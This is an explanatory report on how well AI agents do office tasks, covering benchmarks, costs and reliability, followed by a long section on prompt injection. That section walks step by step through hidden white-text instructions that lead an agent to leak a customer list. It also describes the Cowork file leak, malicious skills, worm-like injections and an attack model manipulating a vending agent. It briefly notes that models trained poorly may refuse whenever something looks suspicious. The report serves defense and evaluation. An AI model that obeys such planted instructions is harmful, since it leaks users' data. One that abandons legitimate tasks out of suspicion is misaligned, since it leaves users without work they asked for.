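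Trust is harder to measure, but checking an agent's work clearly takes effort. OpenAI says programmers adopted agents first because a software project gives the agent clear context and tests make the result easier to verify. Office tasks often lack both. An employee who has to reread every source behind a report may save little time by delegating it. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents at once, so even people who trust agents may reach a limit on how many they can supervise.

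A lack of suitable tasks probably explains much of the low use among individuals. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research on ChatGPT in which nearly half of all prompts were requests for information or advice. Someone who wants a letter from the tax office explained doesn't need an agent that can run programs for an hour.

This explanation is less convincing for organizations, where people work with reports, spreadsheets and forms every day. There, the agent may lack access to the files and systems it needs, or the company may have no process for reviewing its work. Some of OpenAI's data fits this. At the firms that use AI most, 21% of active users work with plugins each week and 19% with skills, compared with 9% and 3% at typical firms, although all of these firms can use the same models. It is unclear whether these tools lead to heavier use, because employees who already rely on agents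 are also more likely to set up plugins. An employer could learn more by giving some teams training, others higher usage limits, and others access to more company systems, then comparing how much each group's use increased.

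## How well agents do office and computer tasks

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a desktop computer and 41.3% on a test of completing freelance projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Both tests are meant to represent real work. Knowing what each test requires and how success is judged helps explain the gap. In desktop tests, a program usually checks the state of the computer afterward. In other tests, professionals judge a finished document, or the standard is whether a client would accept a whole project.

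### Operating a desktop

The best-known desktop test is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released in April 2024. *OSWorld* (2024) describes 369 tasks, each with a script that prepares a real computer environment and another that checks the result. The agent works in a virtual machine running Linux, with ordinary programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In the paper's original results, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

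In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". A run goes roughly like this:

1. The setup script starts the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom.
2. The harness gives the model the request and a view of the screen.
3. The agent lowers the zoom level, looks at the spreadsheet again and ends its run.
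4. The checking program reads the zoom level. If it is below 260%, the agent passes.

The program checks only the result, so the agent can use the mouse, a menu or a keyboard shortcut. But it also passes an agent that zooms out to 10%, which makes the spreadsheet useless. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed every OSWorld task in 2025, gives this as an example of a check that is too lax. Other checks are too strict. In one task, the user asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month without mentioning a time, but the program accepts only a pickup and return at noon.

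### Faulty tasks and repairs

Epoch AI found that many OSWorld tasks require little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, one task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it, which a few lines of Python can do. The method doesn't matter to an employee who wants the cells filled, but a high score could easily mislead a company that needs an agent for software without a scripting interface.

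The reviewers also judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer. Roughly another 10% depended on live websites, which can change. Many instructions were ambiguous. For example, the two reviewers disagreed about whether a request to "align" a text box on a slide meant moving the box or the text inside it. Most tasks were also short, with a median of six actions, and only 5% took more than 50.

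*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs that XLANG Lab made before this review. About ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun blocking automated visitors. Some checks rejected good answers, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the reference but gave the same result. The team mostly rewrote the checks and left the instructions alone, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. It also set up a shared cloud service for running the test, because research groups had been using different machines and sometimes modified tasks.

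Epoch AI reviewed a version released after this repair, so its 10% figure covers only the errors that remained. The checks were still unreliable in 2026. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 runs that the repaired OSWorld had marked as failures. Ten of those verdicts were wrong. In eight cases the program rejected an acceptable solution, and in two the task itself was broken. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The sample is small, so the true share of failures marked wrongly could plausibly be between 10% and 29%. The study did not examine runs marked as successes, some of which may actually have failed, like the spreadsheet at 10% zoom.

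Scores on this version are now too high to separate the best agents well. The top system scored about 61% in July 2025. By August 2026 the leader had reached 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Both are well above the human score of 72%, but that comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the human testers were college students who sometimes used unfamiliar programs and who attempted the tasks before the repairs.

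### Longer desktop tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes XLANG Lab's replacement for OSWorld, which has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original.

One of the tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, work out the right amount from messy receipts, match it to emails and bank records, and find employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should submit. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts.

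The new version avoids many of the old faults. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email and banking services, so their layouts don't change unexpectedly. During quality checks, two people independently completed each task, and the team ran several leading agents on the task to look for loopholes and for correct solutions that the scoring would reject. The human baseline is how long people took rather than how often they succeeded, because the team removed or rewrote the tasks that people found infeasible.

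Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent satisfies, while full completion requires all of them. An agent that fills in the whole expense form correctly but attaches the wrong bank statement might get a partial score above 90% and still not complete the task. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% full completion.

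Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 5 has the highest full-completion score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, at 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%. The same table has another entry for Opus 5 at 31.4%, with the same effort setting and tools. The scores may differ because the two entries used different releases of the tasks.

Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3% is a partial score on OSWorld 2.1, a newer release, and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same set, Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. OpenAI had earlier reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the August release of the offline tasks. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, about seven points, is larger than the gap between some competitors, so scores from different releases should not be ranked together.

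The June models failed mostly because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked for clarification, or skipped the final check. They seldom failed because they could not click. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it was allowed 150 steps or 500.

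Epoch AI's point about screen use still applies to the new version. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to services, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the screen. GPT-5.5's approach worked well when the data had a clear structure, but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

### Professional work judged by experts

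A program can check a zoom level, but it can't easily judge the quality of a legal memo. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, and 220 of the tasks are public. The model has to produce a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation.

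Experts from the same occupation then compare the model's deliverable with one made by a professional, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the model's work is at least as good. Because ties count in the model's favor, a professional compared in this way with an equally skilled one would score somewhat more than 50%.

In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, compared with 38.8% for an earlier model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 as it battles Google's Gemini 3*. GPT-5.4 later scored 83%, according to AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*.

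GPT-5.4 is now several generations old, and OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasizing the GDPval test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that GDPval was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. It called this odd, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by whether a system outperforms people at economically valuable work.

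Scores for recent models more often come from GDPval-AA, a variant that awards rating points. Vellum lists 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1, 1,824 for Opus 5 and 1,711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the points work like chess ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with Opus 5. These ratings show which model produces better work, but not how close that work is to a professional's.

GDPval leaves out much of the work around a deliverable. The professional who wrote the task has already decided what the client needs and which material is relevant. In an office, an agent may have to find the material in several accounts, notice that a figure is out of date, and ask a colleague about it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results, so a vaguer request would probably make them worse.

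### Whole paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the entire project. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. An agent gets no credit for finishing most of a project.

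Manus, the best agent in the original study, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold since October 2025, but Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half of the projects.

### Why one model gets such different scores

The table shows Anthropic's figures for four models. AA-Briefcase is a test of knowledge work that scores deliverables against a list of criteria.

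| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | AA-Briefcase, criteria score | Remote Labor Index, whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 66.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 61.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 61.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 52.0% | 20.8% |

Some of the gap between the columns comes from scoring. If OSWorld gave credit only for complete tasks, its scores would be much closer to those for the freelance projects, as the 77.7% and 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 suggest. All-or-nothing scoring can also make progress look sudden. A model that stops making the last one or two mistakes in each project would improve only slightly under partial-credit scoring, but it would complete many more projects.

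Freelance projects also involve different work from desktop tasks. They often require a polished video or a technical drawing, and a client may notice a flaw that isn't on any checklist. That probably explains why desktop scores don't predict project scores well. Opus 5.5 scores only about two points below Fable 5.2 on OSWorld but completes about half as many projects, while GPT-6 Astra has the lowest desktop score of the four and roughly matches Opus 5.5 on projects.

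The ranking of two models can depend on how the same work is scored. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by five points on the test's criteria, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher rating (1,800 to 1,785). A document can apparently meet more of the listed requirements and still be slightly less appealing overall.

An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Snorkel AI lists results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks when it ran in Codex, but 7.9% when it ran in ChatGPT.

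These pass rates are much lower than the 83% on GDPval, but the scoring is also stricter. On GDPval, an AI model wins if its work is better overall than a professional's, which can also contain mistakes, whereas a financial model has to pass every check. The leading models pass between about a fifth and a half of the tasks on several other tests of professional work in Snorkel AI's list. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%.

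### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because an agent has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each has a 99% chance of success, and one error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good:

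0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Catching errors can be as valuable as making fewer of them, and the benefit is larger in longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in the first OSWorld 2.0 results. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 4% chance of completing 318 steps without one. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected rises to 73%.

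Agents may catch far fewer than nine errors in ten. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied noticed only about one mistake in seven when nothing was visibly broken. At that rate, the 100-step task would succeed about 42% of the time, only slightly more often than with no repairs. In OSWorld 2.0, the first models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. Dong and colleagues found that planning mistakes and missing or faulty checks caused more of the genuine failures than misplaced clicks did.

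The calculation shows why small error rates matter, but it treats errors as independent, when one mistake often leads to another. An agent that reads the wrong exchange rate in step 5 may convert thirty hotel bills incorrectly, even though it performs every later step as planned. Steps also differ in importance. A click that misses a menu delays the agent by a few seconds, while a wrong account number can ruin the whole task.

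Difficulty also varies between tasks, so errors cluster in some of them. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 satisfied about 78% of checkpoints. If a task had 27 checkpoints and the model had an independent 78% chance of satisfying each one, it would complete only about one task in a thousand. It actually completed 44%, because it got everything right on many tasks and missed several checkpoints on others. A company should therefore test an agent on its own tasks, since an average over easy and hard tasks may not reflect how well the agent does on either kind.

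### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers sometimes report how often a model solves a task at least once in several attempts. This rate can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt, and higher still than the rate of succeeding on every attempt. If a model has an 88% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 99.98% of the time, but it will succeed all four times only about 60% of the time.

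OpenAI published success rates for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out how a program operates without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt but only 68.7% within four. It evidently kept failing on the same tasks, because it would have solved about 96% within four attempts if the attempts had been independent.

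If 88.0% is GPT-6 Astra's average over the four attempts, these figures imply that it solved between 54% and 84% of the tasks all four times.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency in their test of questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered nearly every question correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. The figure for office tasks could be higher or lower, since an agent has many more chances to make mistakes but can also check its work.

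Which measure is more relevant to an employee depends on the task. Someone who wants a poster can ask for four versions and use the best, so success within four attempts is a reasonable measure, as long as the employee can recognize a good poster. A weekly sales report, however, has to be right every week. If the agent has a 98% chance of getting each report right and the weeks are independent, the chance of a whole year without a faulty report is only about 35%.

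### Time and money

Agents can now finish some long tasks faster than people. From simulations on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. The median time for a person is about 96 minutes per task across the full set, which is not limited to offline tasks. The agents' times exclude any time a person spends checking the result, and they include attempts that did not fully succeed.

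The employee can do something else during those 40 minutes, so what matters more is how much of the employee's own time the agent saves. Suppose the agent has a 44% chance of completing a 96-minute task, checking takes 15 minutes, and the employee has to redo every failed task from the beginning:

15 + 0.56 × 96 ≈ 69 minutes

The employee saves 27 minutes on average. If checking takes longer than about 42 minutes, the employee would finish sooner by doing the task alone. An employee who can repair a nearly finished expense claim instead of starting again will save more time. One who overlooks the wrong bank statement will seem to save the most, but the finance department will send the claim back.

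Failed attempts also raise the price. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports the average cost of an attempt with each of the first models. Dividing that cost by the share of fully completed tasks gives the amount spent for each success:

| Model, June 2026 | Cost per attempt | Full completion | Cost per completed task | Attempts to check per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | 4.9 |
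| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | 21.7 |

At $40 an hour, 1.6 hours of a person's work costs $64. Only MiniMax M3 appears cheaper, but checking its work makes it more expensive than a person. At 15 minutes per attempt, checking 21.7 attempts takes more than five hours and adds $217. The comparison is rough because 1.6 hours is a median and the model costs are averages, but in June a person was clearly cheaper for most of these tasks.

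The balance has probably shifted since then. If a model with Opus 4.7's cost per attempt completed 44% of the tasks, each success would cost about $76, not counting the cost of checking. Some prices per token have also fallen. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. But a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens per task as GPT-5.5.

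Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar argument when GPT-6 Astra appeared. He said customers want to know "the price per task", and that an expensive model that gets the work right the first time may cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries and human corrections. OpenAI says Astra's cost per completed software task is about 57% lower than its predecessor's. That figure covers only programming, where automatic tests do much of the checking.

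Patwardhan and colleagues also examined whether models under human oversight could do GDPval tasks faster and more cheaply than experts working alone. They estimated the possible savings but didn't run a trial in which some employees use an agent and others don't. Such a trial could also measure how long employees spend explaining tasks and how often they approve incorrect work.

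## Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

Most of the office tests in the previous section gave agents material that nobody had tampered with. At work, agents also read email, web pages and documents from strangers, who can add instructions to them. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material an agent reads to make the agent follow that person's instructions instead of its user's.

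### Why a model can mistake a stranger for its user

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to treat the user's messages as orders and a web page as information. But nothing in the software enforces this learned distinction. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

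An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because some are part of its task. In the expense task from OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to follow a PDF guide and then change the claim when a new email arrives, and an email from a stranger can look much like the one it should act on.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for data. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

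An attacker can hide instructions in text that imitates the model's own reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a user asks for customer interviews about a database product, and one search result contains such text, including an invented rule about uploading a folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 requested the upload, while GPT-5.6 ignored the text. OpenAI says this type of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

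### From an email to a leaked file

Suppose the shop owner from the section on permissions has an agent that can read the shop's mailbox and documents folder and browse the web. The owner asks it to summarize the new email.

1. A stranger has written to ask about prices. Below the question is a paragraph in white text on a white background, addressed to AI assistants, that asks for the shop's customer list.
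2. The agent calls the email connector, and the harness adds the text of the new messages to the record. The white paragraph now looks the same as the rest.
3. The model takes the paragraph for part of its task and opens the customer list.
4. The model writes a tool call that sends the list to a web address from the paragraph, and the harness carries it out.
5. The agent gives the owner an accurate summary of the email, including the price inquiry, and doesn't mention the list.

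Every tool call used access that the owner had granted, and nobody broke into the computer or stole a password. The owner could have read the email on a screen without noticing anything odd. A model that detected the trick would not have acted on the paragraph at step 3. A network filter or an approval request might have stopped step 4.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these three would have protected the shop. Without access to the documents folder, the agent would have had no customer list to send. If it had read only the owner's files, the stranger's paragraph would never have reached it. If it had been unable to send data out, the list would have stayed in its record.

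A general-purpose agent tends to meet all three conditions because people want it for work that involves all three. Access to a mailbox can be enough, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. An agent can also send data out in many less obvious ways, such as adding stolen text to the address of a web page or image it loads, or putting it in a link for the user to click. Connectors make the combination more likely, because users can add one for private files and another for public websites without considering what the two allow together. Willison describes a GitHub connector that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

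Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such weaknesses by early 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. That works for a product with a few known routes, but an agent with a shell and a browser has far more. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call such agents "insecure by default" because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged access.

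An attacker can still cause harm through an agent that can't send private data out. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

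### What memory, skills and always-on work change

An attack on an agent with memory can succeed days after it arrives. The security company Palo Alto Networks warns in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that instructions hidden in a forwarded WhatsApp message can still be in OpenClaw's context a week later. A detector that checks each message separately may not flag any of them.

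Memory also makes the three conditions harder to keep apart. The shop owner might let the agent read strangers' email on Monday without access to the documents, and work with the documents on Thursday without access to email. But if the agent saved part of the hidden paragraph in its notes on Monday, it will read that text again on Thursday.

An agent is supposed to follow its skills, so training a model to distrust instructions in web pages gives little protection against a malicious skill that the user has installed. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* notes that a new OpenClaw skill may be able to use all of the agent's tools, including the shell. A skill for formatting recipes could therefore read the user's saved keys.

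An always-on agent reads new material when nobody is watching, so an attacker can choose when to send it. The agent also sends messages that other agents may read. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents that read the injected text copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could find it. This happened only in simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist these injections, and outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents can write to shared places.

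### The file leak in Claude Cowork

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated a way to steal files from it. The attack used the gap in the network filter described in the section on permissions. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document that seemed to contain a skill for analyzing real estate. The document also contained instructions in text too small and pale to see.

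When the user asked for an analysis, Claude uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration, but in a separate test the much stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way. Both attacks were staged and took nothing from real customers.

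According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in Anthropic's ordinary chat product before Cowork launched and reported it to the company, which acknowledged it but didn't fix it. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that it was unfair to expect this of people who don't program, and the attack supports his objection because the instructions were hidden from the user.

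According to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged the risk after the report and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later changed the network filter, which closed this route but doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users can download skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive describes a skill that looked normal but led to a program that steals information from Macs. The author downloaded the program safely and used the scanning service VirusTotal to identify it. Such a program can take saved passwords, browser cookies, and the keys to developer and cloud accounts.

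Once a program like this is running, it no longer depends on tricking the model, and OpenClaw's usual setup has no sandbox to limit what the program can reach.

OpenClaw says its team has since rebuilt ClawHub's security with help from the software company Convex and is still removing bad skills. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals from developers whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged. Handling these false alarms leaves moderators less time to look for harmful skills that the check has missed.

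### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on where the agent works and how many times the attacker can try. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 against attackers that adapted their methods. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a screen with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

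Newer models resist hidden instructions much better on some tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
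| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model did better, but an outside firm designed the test.

In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were representative, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

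Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The one exception, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), was that the model had become more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This is a hard case for any model, because a stranger's email looks like part of the request once an employee pastes it into the chat.

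Small models used to be much easier to attack than large ones, but the gap is narrowing. Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and screen control, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic ran those tests with and without probes that detect prompt injection. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 still did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in screen control.

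### What happens when attackers keep trying

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker, and calls it a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Real attempts are not independent. The table compares this kind of calculation with measured results from Gray Swan's benchmarks. The figures for Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

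| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones in every row, probably because a model that resists an attack in one situation tends to resist similar attacks there too. Treating attempts as independent therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts on a single target, but it could understate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure and changes the method.

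An attacker who doesn't care which victim responds has an easier task. Sending the same email to 10,000 agents takes little effort, and if each agent has a 1% chance of following the instructions hidden in it, the attack succeeds against 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it compete against other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

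After this kind of training, a model can still complete as many tasks as before, or nearly as many, because the training also rewards it for doing its work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected. But if the training is poorly designed, a model may learn to stop working whenever something looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

The most serious objection is that training may protect a model mainly against attacks like those used in the training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, but the model failed on 3.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test. When attackers had up to 15 attempts, it did barely better than GPT-5.5. The tests use different kinds of attack, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the large improvement on OpenAI's test didn't carry over to Gray Swan's.

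*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

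The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers took over 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The sample is small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, it mostly reworded that trick.

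The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times still exploited as many as four of the 40 weak spots. Without an attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before training. That small gain could be due to chance, but it suggests that the training didn't make the agent too cautious.

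### Detecting attacks

A detector checks incoming text, or the model's internal activity as it reads, for signs of an attack. Developers can add one without retraining the model and update it when they learn of a new attack. When Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attacks' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Detectors can prevent an agent from completing many tasks, because they sometimes remove material the agent needs. PromptGuard, for example, discards an email it considers suspicious, even if most of the email is an ordinary order from a customer. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues tested a detector with GPT-4o when they introduced AgentDojo in 2024. The detector reduced successful attacks to about 8%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from about 69% to 41%. Current detectors probably raise fewer false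 alarms.

Willison's main objection to detectors is that attackers will look for whatever they miss. Vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Missing 5% might be tolerable if the errors were random, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until the detector misses it, and then send it to everyone.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

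Other designs assume that the model will sometimes believe a stranger and try to make that harmless. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email, and writes a short program. The reading model sees the email but has no tools. For the shop owner's request, the program might be:

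```
emails  = get_new_email()
summary = reading_model("Summarize these emails", emails)
show_to_owner(summary)
```

The stranger's paragraph can reach only the reading model. It might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the customer list, because the planning model wrote the program before the reading model received the email.

Some programs have to use information from a message, such as an address for a reply, so CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. If a program tries to send the customer list to an address from a stranger's email, CaMeL can follow a fixed rule and either block the action or ask the owner. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks how information flows and, according to PYMNTS, enforces its limits with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment.

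In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The seven-point loss is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. The guarantee covers only the actions its rules control, so a stranger can still get a false price into the agent's summary.

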